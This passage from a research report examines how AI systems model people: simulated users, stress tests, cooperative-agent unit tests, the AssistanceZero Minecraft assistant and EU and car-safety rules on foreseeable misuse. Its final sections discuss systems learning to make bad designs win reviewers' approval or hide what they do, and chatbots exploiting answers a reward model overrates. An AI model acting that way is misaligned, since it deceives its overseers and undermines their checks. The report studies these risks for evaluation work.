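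Liu and colleagues suggest that models may learn to assume people are rational by training on books and articles whose editors have removed the mistakes. People also tend to assume that others are rational when interpreting their choices, and GPT-4o's interpretations correlated with people's at 0.97. A simulated user can therefore seem realistic to a developer who reads the conversations but still behave unlike real users.

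Several later studies found similar errors. In one game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. Perfect reasoners would all choose 0, but real groups don't, so choosing 0 usually loses. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models often lost by playing "too smart". The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 among these models.

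GPT-5 made a similar error about a story in which someone moves a girl's violin while she is outside. It predicted that people would favor the container where she left the violin at a rate of 80% to 85%, but the actual rate was 59% to 71% (*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). About half of its written reasoning referred to published studies with high success rates, so it may have recalled those studies instead of considering how people would respond to this version.

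However, newer models are too rational only on some tasks. Bini and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, but often gave rational ones on tasks about beliefs. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a cheaper product and a better one. Like people, every model chose the better product more often when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade.

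A theory of human choice predicts that such prompts make people care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of model-prompt combinations showed both changes. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably make the choices more human-like. These researchers studied the models' own choices, while Liu and colleagues studied models' predictions about people. The findings are still relevant to simulated users, because a simulated user also has to make choices.

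Simulated groups can also agree too easily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), simulated groups reached identical answers to a logic puzzle more often than groups of people did. Reasoning mode increased agreement, but on a new version of the puzzle, most of the answers the groups agreed on were wrong.

### Simulators that withhold, revise and push back

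In late 2026, researchers tried several ways to make simulated users more realistic. Developers had already built uncooperative simulators by telling a model to be difficult, but Phan and colleagues cite evidence that such instructions lead to exaggerated behavior. They trained their simulator, MIMESIS, on real conversations and on users' accounts of why they wrote each message. They also trained it on 13 kinds of realistic behavior, including withholding criteria, gradually changing requirements and not answering clarifying questions.

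MIMESIS outscored three leading general-purpose models on four measures of realism, including the Carnegie Mellon index. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded on 82% to 84% of tau-bench tasks when those three models simulated the customers. With simulators built specifically to imitate users, including MIMESIS, its success rate was within about 10 points of the 63.6% that Phan and colleagues give for real users. But Zhou and colleagues reported the same 63.6% for a different agent, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, they compared two different agents, and some of the gap between the results with simulated and real users may exist because GPT-5.5 is better at the tasks.

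The researchers also trained agents in conversation with MIMESIS. Across eight environments and nine simulators not used in training, these agents averaged 29.5 points, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The MIMESIS-trained agents scored higher with all nine simulators, but the simulators may be unrealistic in the same ways, and the researchers did not test the trained agents with people.

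In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) describe CUE, a system that converts a recorded conversation into a list of numbers representing the user's behavior and style, then turns those numbers into instructions for any language model. They tested it on 483 of the human conversations from the Carnegie Mellon study. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each simulated success rate and the human rate of 61%. It includes Persona Policies, an earlier method that generates human-like characters for the model to play.

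| Model playing the user | Standard instructions | CUE | Persona Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 9 | 9 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 12 | 34 |

CUE improved the prediction for Gemini, made no difference for GPT and made it worse for Llama. Compared with the standard simulator, Persona Policies produced conversations that were much harder for a judge to tell from real ones, but it predicted success less accurately with all three models. Kantharuban and Mueller explain that making a character more human-like can also change how difficult the task is or how much the user cooperates. Developers therefore need to check predicted success rates separately from realism.

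Another test is whether simulated users react to what the assistant says. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real conversations in which a chatbot had either challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Language models wrote their own versions of the user's next message, and another model judged whether each real or simulated message pushed back.

| User | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
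|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real people pushed back more when challenged, but GPT-6 Luna pushed back equally often whether or not it was challenged. Luna's pushback depended more on whether the chatbot's position was correct. In one conversation, the chatbot endorsed a user's mistaken claim about black holes. The real user repeated the claim, but Luna, playing that user, argued against it. Claude Opus and Sonnet responded to challenges more as people did, but pushed back at least twice as often overall. The Claude results come from only 200 conversations.

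Some of Luna's replies to challenges restated the request without openly disagreeing. Counting the ones that seemed to be disguised insistence would shrink the gap between Luna and real people from 12 points to between 5 and 8. The remaining gap still matters for sycophancy tests in which a simulated user pressures a chatbot. If the simulated user applies pressure mainly when the chatbot is wrong, the test won't show whether the chatbot gives in when the user is wrong.

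Huang tried two remedies. Showing Luna real replies from similar conversations made it push back less often, but no more selectively. Huang also told Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown and to respond to whether the chatbot agreed. With these instructions, the difference between Luna's responses to challenges and to endorsements was close to that of real people, mainly because Luna less often corrected the beliefs it was supposed to hold. It still disputed about half of the mistaken challenges, while real users in the study disputed about a quarter.

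### Finding faults and predicting success

Simulation is still valuable because it is inexpensive, lets developers repeat a test under nearly the same conditions, and can produce rare behavior on demand. If one customer in 10,000 tries to get two refunds for the same order, a company might need thousands of real conversations to see it once, but developers can simulate a hundred such customers.

Simulators are useful for finding faults. If an agent cancels the wrong flight when a simulated customer corrects a booking number, the developer can see the error and fix it. It doesn't matter exactly how often real customers do this, as long as some might.

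To predict an agent's success rate, a simulator must produce each kind of behavior about as often as people do. Suppose an agent succeeds with 90% of customers who explain everything at once and 50% of those who reveal facts gradually. If 80% of simulated customers explain everything at once, the agent will score 82% in testing. If only 40% of real customers do, the agent will succeed with 66% of all real customers. A simulator that always revealed facts gradually would expose the agent's trouble with such customers sooner, but its predicted success rate of 50% would also be wrong.

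Simulators can also miss faults. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared GPT's choices with those of 3,431 people who showed where they would click first on a website, app or diagram. GPT's pattern of clicks differed significantly from theirs in 53% of tasks, and neither giving GPT personas nor using a newer model with step-by-step reasoning made a meaningful difference. A page that confuses people could therefore pass the test if GPT clicks in the right place. The researchers are affiliated with a user-research company, which may have a commercial interest in studies with real people.

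Comparing two agents requires a less accurate simulation than predicting either one's success rate, because an error that affects both equally doesn't change which ranks higher. But simulated customers who volunteer everything give more help to an agent that is bad at asking questions, which can change the ranking. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

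## How to stress-test a method that relies on a human model

A simulated customer can differ from real ones in many ways at once, so if an agent does worse with real people, the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the drop. A stress test breaks one assumption about people at a time and measures how much the system's performance falls.

### A procedure in seven steps

The procedure below is a synthesis. Researchers and regulators have published most of its parts, but the combination is not an established standard.

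1. Write the assumed behavior down as something that observation could contradict. "The driver supervises the car" is too vague. "Drivers brake or steer within three seconds of a stopped car coming into view, 99 times out of 100" is testable. The demand for a written statement is part of the synthesis, though the EU AI Act also requires companies to set test thresholds in advance.
2. Measure how far real users depart from the statement. Hong and colleagues use the KL divergence for this, but a simple count of late reactions may be enough. The synthesis adds separate measurements for different groups of users, because an average can hide a group that behaves very differently.
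3. Change the assumed behavior in named directions, one at a time. Hong and colleagues simulated short-sighted people and people with false beliefs about what their actions would do. Freedman and colleagues simulated people who lacked some of the options a robot thought they had. The synthesis adds fatigue, strategic behavior and change over time, which contributed to the failures of approval prompts, Tay and Google Flu Trends.
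4. Plot the value people lose against the size of the departure. Hong and colleagues plotted errors in the inferred reward, and Freedman and colleagues measured lost reward without varying the size of the mismatch. Combining the two is part of the synthesis.
5. Repeat the tests with people whose data did not help build the model. Machine-learning researchers routinely hold back data in this way, as Carroll and colleagues did with half of their *Overcooked* recordings.
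6. Check whether the system notices that its model no longer fits, and what it does next. Freedman and colleagues suggested that a robot could switch to a safe default when a person does something it considered impossible. Making this a required test is part of the synthesis.
7. Keep measuring after release. Car-safety guidance and EU law both call for this.

The plot in the fourth step needs closely spaced measurements, because losses can appear suddenly. In the café example, the near café is worth 3 points to the person and the far one is worth 5. Suppose an app ignores delay and recommends whichever café seems to be better, judging by the person's visits.

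| Share of the far café's value that remains after delay | Error in the inferred advantage | Value lost by following the app |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 61% | 1.95 | 0 |
| 59% | 2.05 | 2 |
| 43% | 2.85 | 2 |

The error in the inferred values grows steadily as the share falls, but the recommendation is right down to 60% and wrong below that. A tester who tried only 90% and 70% would therefore conclude that the app tolerates impatience well. If users differ in how impatient they are, the average loss will rise gradually as more of them pass that point, so the plot should show individual users as well as the average.

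### Studying people before the system exists

Developers can start the second step before they have a working system. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposes experiments in which people play the AI's part. It argues that many doubts about training methods are doubts about human psychology, and that only experiments can settle them.

Irving and Askell's main example is debate, a proposed training method in which two AIs argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The method relies on judges who can tell honest arguments from misleading ones. Irving and Askell suspect that debate would correct the biases of judges above some threshold of ability and amplify the biases of judges below it. They describe this as an intuition, and nobody can tell from theory alone which side people are on.

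One informal debate trial exposed a wrong assumption about judges without using any AI. Two people debated a question in theoretical computer science before a judge who was not an expert. The judge picked the debater who argued for the false answer. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realized it. For a second debate, the researchers let a judge ask questions along the way.

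In 2019 the practical reason for using people was that AI systems couldn't hold such a debate. Language models now can, but human stand-ins are still useful for testing a design that nobody has built. They are imperfect substitutes because a person who is lying may hesitate in ways that an AI would not, and experts usually have little practice at defending false claims about their subject.

### Unit tests for cooperative agents

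Software engineers check programs with unit tests, each of which runs the program on a particular input and checks the result. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, adapted this method to agents that play *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. They had first tried evaluating agents with human partners, but people varied so much that a clear result would have required a huge sample.

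The researchers listed unusual situations and turned each into starting positions where the right response is obvious. To find more situations, they watched trained agents play together and also played with them. Some tests involve the state of the kitchen, such as a finished soup left on a counter. Others involve the partner's behavior. In one, the partner insists on delivering a soup and the agent has to get out of the way. In another, the partner stands still, as if the player had left the keyboard, and the agent should take over the partner's work.

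No agent trained with reinforcement learning scored above 65%. A hand-written planning program scored 86% on the kitchen tests and 95% on tests of how agents respond to a partner's immediate behavior, which suggests that the tests were not unreasonably hard.

The test results often conflicted with the usual measure, the average reward an agent earns with a set of simulated partners. For example, starting training games from positions in recordings of people playing together generally raised the test scores, but average reward stayed the same or fell, depending on the training partner. A developer who looked only at average reward would have seen no reason to keep the change.

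Average reward can also make an agent look better than it is. Training with a mixture of imitation networks and planning programs raised average reward without improving the test scores much. Knott and colleagues think this was probably because the partners used to calculate average reward were the same kind of mixture.

The tests with an inactive or random partner come closest to the sixth step, since the agent is supposed to notice from the partner's past behavior that something is wrong. But the planning program kept almost no record of past moves and still scored 75% on them, so an agent can pass many of these tests without noticing the problem.

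Knott and colleagues left out situations with more than one reasonable response, and they stress that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust. Their tests reveal particular faults but don't show how common those faults would be with real partners.

### The procedure applied to AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps a person build a house in Minecraft. The assistant suits this procedure because its human model is a separate program that researchers can inspect and change. The person sees a blueprint but the assistant doesn't, so it has to infer the house from the person's actions. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

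To build the human model, the researchers recorded 18 games by five people. In half the games the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player acted as the assistant, much as Irving and Askell recommend. The researchers then compared eight human models. Two were trained only to earn points, three imitated the recordings, and three combined imitation with planning. The table shows both models trained only to earn points and the best predictor from each of the other two types.

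| Human model | Error in predicting people's moves (lower is better) | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-seeking planner | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The imitation model predicted single moves best but built far too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. Adding planning made its pace much more realistic and its predictions only slightly worse. A developer who checked only prediction accuracy or only pace could have chosen a poor model.

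The researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight. Assistants trained with the two reward-seeking models did worst, and those trained with the combined models did best overall. The final assistant learned alongside the combined model in the table. Its neural network uses everything both players have done to estimate what the house looks like and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these estimates to simulate possible sequences of moves, then makes the move that seems most useful.

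With the simulated person, the assistant reduced the number of building actions from 245 to 179 (27%), and slightly more of the house was finished. Another assistant, trained to imitate the experienced player, reduced the number by only about four.

Sixteen people then built houses that the assistant had never seen in training. After a practice round, each built the same house alone, with the new assistant, with the rival and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the rival's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. Many were impressed that the new assistant removed the remaining wrong blocks after they had removed one or two.

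Laidlaw and colleagues therefore completed the first step by writing the human model as a program that gives every possible action a probability. They also tested the assistant with 16 people, at least 11 of whom had not supplied the recordings. They did part of the second step by measuring prediction errors, but only on the games of the five people who had supplied the recordings. They started the third by testing each assistant with eight human models, but the models differed in several ways at once, so the results don't show which kinds of human error matter. The paper doesn't report plotting value lost against the size of a departure or testing whether the assistant notices a bad fit. Measurement after release doesn't yet apply because this is a research system.

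The missing tests would be fairly easy to run, because a researcher could modify the simulated player. The following examples come from this report, not the paper.

| Departure | Change to the simulated player | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | Always works on the nearest unfinished block | The assistant misreads the order of work as a clue to the design |
| False belief | Misreads the blueprint and builds one row off | The assistant extends the mistake |
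| Missing option | Doesn't know how to remove blocks | The assistant treats its own uncorrected errors as approved |
| Fatigue | Stops correcting errors after ten minutes | The assistant's later errors remain |
| Strategy | Places a few blocks as hints and waits | The assistant waits too, or treats the hints as finished work |
| Change over time | Chooses a different roof halfway through | The assistant keeps building the old one |

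To test the false belief, a researcher could misplace 5%, 10%, and then 20% of the player's blocks and plot how much of the house ends up wrong. Testing the missing option seems especially important because learning from corrections was one of the assistant's most useful abilities, and it depends on people making corrections.

The human study could not reveal a failure caused by a changing goal, because participants had a blueprint. People who use an assistant for their own projects often work out what they want along the way.

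### Measuring what happens when advice goes bad

A design that relies on people to catch an AI's errors needs a different test, in which the AI gets worse and researchers observe the people. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes such a method, called the Resilience Stress Test. It compares a person's performance before and after the advice deteriorates. If q₀ is performance beforehand and q₁ to q_K are performance in K equal periods afterwards, the score is

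FR = 1 − (1/K) × Σ max(1 − q_k/q₀, 0)

Each term in the sum is the share of the original performance the person lost in that period. A score of 1 means no loss in any period, and performing better than before in one period can't cancel a loss in another.

Liu tested the measure on data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants. In a chess study, participants chose a move, received advice from an AI and then made a final choice. For one group, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after 20 of the 30 trials. The share of good final moves was 69.6% in the ten trials before the change, 20.8% in the next five and 32.8% in the last five. These are drops of 70% and 53% from the original share, which give a score of about 0.385. Only about 8% of the participants included in the individual analysis regained at least 90% of their earlier performance.

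The moves people chose before seeing the advice didn't get significantly worse, so the positions hadn't become harder. But the starting score of 69.6% included the benefit of good advice. Someone who ignored every bad suggestion could still have scored lower without that benefit, so the score doesn't measure only how badly people were misled.

For studies in which advice is occasionally wrong, Liu compares each person's answers before and after seeing the wrong advice. In an art task, wrong advice reduced accuracy from 51.2% to 34.0%. Among the 223 dermatologists mentioned earlier, accuracy fell from 51.0% to 43.9%. The tasks and participants differed too much to show that expertise caused the dermatologists' smaller drop.

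People can do well on this measure by distrusting all advice. In the art task, those who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. Liu therefore recommends also reporting how people perform when the advice is good. A tutorial in another of the studies made people better at judging their own performance but had no clear effect on their accuracy when the AI misled them, which is a reason to be skeptical of training as a remedy for overreliance.

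All of these results come from data that Liu had already examined while developing the method. A new study with the measure chosen in advance would be a stronger test.

### Foreseeable misuse in car safety and EU law

Carmakers already have a standard that treats predictable human error as a design problem. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that can arise even when nothing in the car is broken, such as when a camera works as designed but cannot recognize a stopped car at night. It also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse." The standard applies to design, testing, and activities after the car is on the road.

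This makes the manufacturer responsible for predicting misuse. If drivers predictably look at a navigation screen while the car steers itself, the safety analysis still has to cover that behavior, even if the manual warns against it.

The standard excludes "feature abuse", its term for deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use. GlobalSpec's *Road vehicles* quotes an example from the final draft, in which a driver attaches a substitute hand to the steering wheel to fool the sensor. The exclusion means manufacturers don't have to plan for every determined cheat. But deliberate abuse can be just as predictable as carelessness, and applying the same exclusion to chatbots would leave out attacks like the one on Tay.

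The EU AI Act's definition of foreseeable misuse seems broader. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as any use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", and does not exclude deliberate acts.

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires companies that provide high-risk systems to evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and to update the evaluation with data collected after release. They must also test the system before release against measures and probability thresholds they set beforehand. These duties have the same postponed deadlines as the rules on human oversight.

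Article 9 supports several steps of the procedure but doesn't prescribe how to carry them out. A company could set a threshold for its software's accuracy but none for how often users catch errors. The article also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

### Three ways to respond to a fragile human model

When a small departure causes a large loss, designers can improve the human model, keep the system uncertain about it, or make the system depend less on modeling people.

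Better human models tend to produce better systems. In the comparison by Laidlaw and colleagues, the most realistic models generally led to the most helpful assistants. Hong and colleagues' encouraging theorem also supports this where its conditions hold. But biases are hard to learn from behavior without prior knowledge, as Shah and colleagues concluded in the 2019 study that Hong and colleagues cite. Designers do have some prior knowledge, because psychologists have documented many biases, and knowing the kind of bias often helps even when the assumed strength is wrong. But a designer still has to decide which behavior counts as a mistake, because data alone can't settle that.

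A system can stay uncertain about which human model is right. Suppose the café app gives equal probability to two models. In one, delay has no effect and the near café is better by 0.85 points. In the other, delay distorts the visits and the far café is better by 2 points. On average the far café is ahead by 0.575 points, so the app recommends it. Identifying the right model would let the app recommend the near café when it is better, which would add 0.425 points on average. That gain is a reason to ask the person a day ahead, when the two models predict different answers.

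This works only if the correct model, or one close to it, is on the list. An app that considers only delay and no delay can't discover that the person goes to the near café to meet a friend. Irving and Askell hope that an uncertain system can usually fall back on doing nothing until people have thought further. They acknowledge that this doesn't work for urgent decisions, such as which way a car should swerve when its brakes fail.

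*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues for more research on systems that model people as little as possible. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's, rather than feeds or building games. In its main example, an AGI designs a city's transit network and people review the design. If the AGI has learned what reviewers approve of, their approval is weaker evidence that the design is good.

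Reviewers' approval can become much weaker evidence that a design is good once the system adapts to them. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the possible designs are good, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good designs and 20% of the bad ones. An approved design then has an 82% chance of being good. If the system has learned to make bad designs attractive and reviewers approve 80% of them, the chance falls to 53%, even though the reviewers are just as careful. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject.

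They also argue that bugs are more dangerous in a system that knows a lot about people. If an error reversed its goal, a system built to satisfy human preferences might do much more harm than one built to solve puzzles. Knowing the mistakes people make would also help a faulty system manipulate them or hide what it was doing.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models is difficult, because most useful tasks involve human wishes. A transit system, for example, has to suit its passengers, and the official BART forecast shows what can happen when planners model travelers badly. One possible compromise is to give the AI data about how passengers travel but not about what reviewers approve. The AI could still learn something about reviewers, because they probably resemble passengers in many ways.

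Deployed systems can reduce their dependence on people in particular places, as Ford's does by limiting hands-free driving to suitable highways. A stress test can show where such changes would help most. If performance collapses when users tire, and nobody can measure their tiredness reliably, removing the need for constant attention is probably better than refining a model of fatigue.

### What a passed test establishes

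No finite set of tests can rule out every harmful error. In tasks with continuous actions, there could always be someone whose tiny departures from the model cause a large error, like the person in Hong and colleagues' theorem. A critic could therefore argue that passing the tests gives false reassurance.

But such people should be rare, and a test with randomly chosen users can limit how common serious failures are, even if it can't show that there are none. If *n* people try a system and none has a serious failure, the true failure rate is below

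1 − 0.05^(1/n)

with 95% confidence. For 16 people the limit is about 17%, and for 300 it is about 1%. In a service with a million users, 1% would still be 10,000 people. The calculation also assumes that the people tested are typical of future users and that their behavior won't change.

Testing on ordinary cases offers much less reassurance when something is searching for the system's weaknesses. KataGo could play millions of ordinary games without encountering the strategy that a program trained to beat it found. Training on human feedback can involve a similar search, because it rewards a chatbot for any answer that the reward model overrates. A reward model that judges ordinary answers well may fail on answers written to score highly, so developers need to test the reward model again after training the chatbot.

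Irving and Askell make the same point about debate. If researchers chose debaters at random, honest ones might win only because the others were bad at lying. A useful experiment needs debaters who have practiced and have a reason to win. For a deployed product, the equivalent is to pay skilled people to look for failures, then add what they find to the tests.

A passed test is most informative when developers state its conditions. For the building assistant, they might find that finishing a house takes at most 5% more actions when the player misplaces up to 10% of their blocks. That result doesn't cover a player who misplaces 30%, or one who never corrects the assistant. But developers can check whether real players stay within the 10% limit, and test again if those players start making more mistakes.
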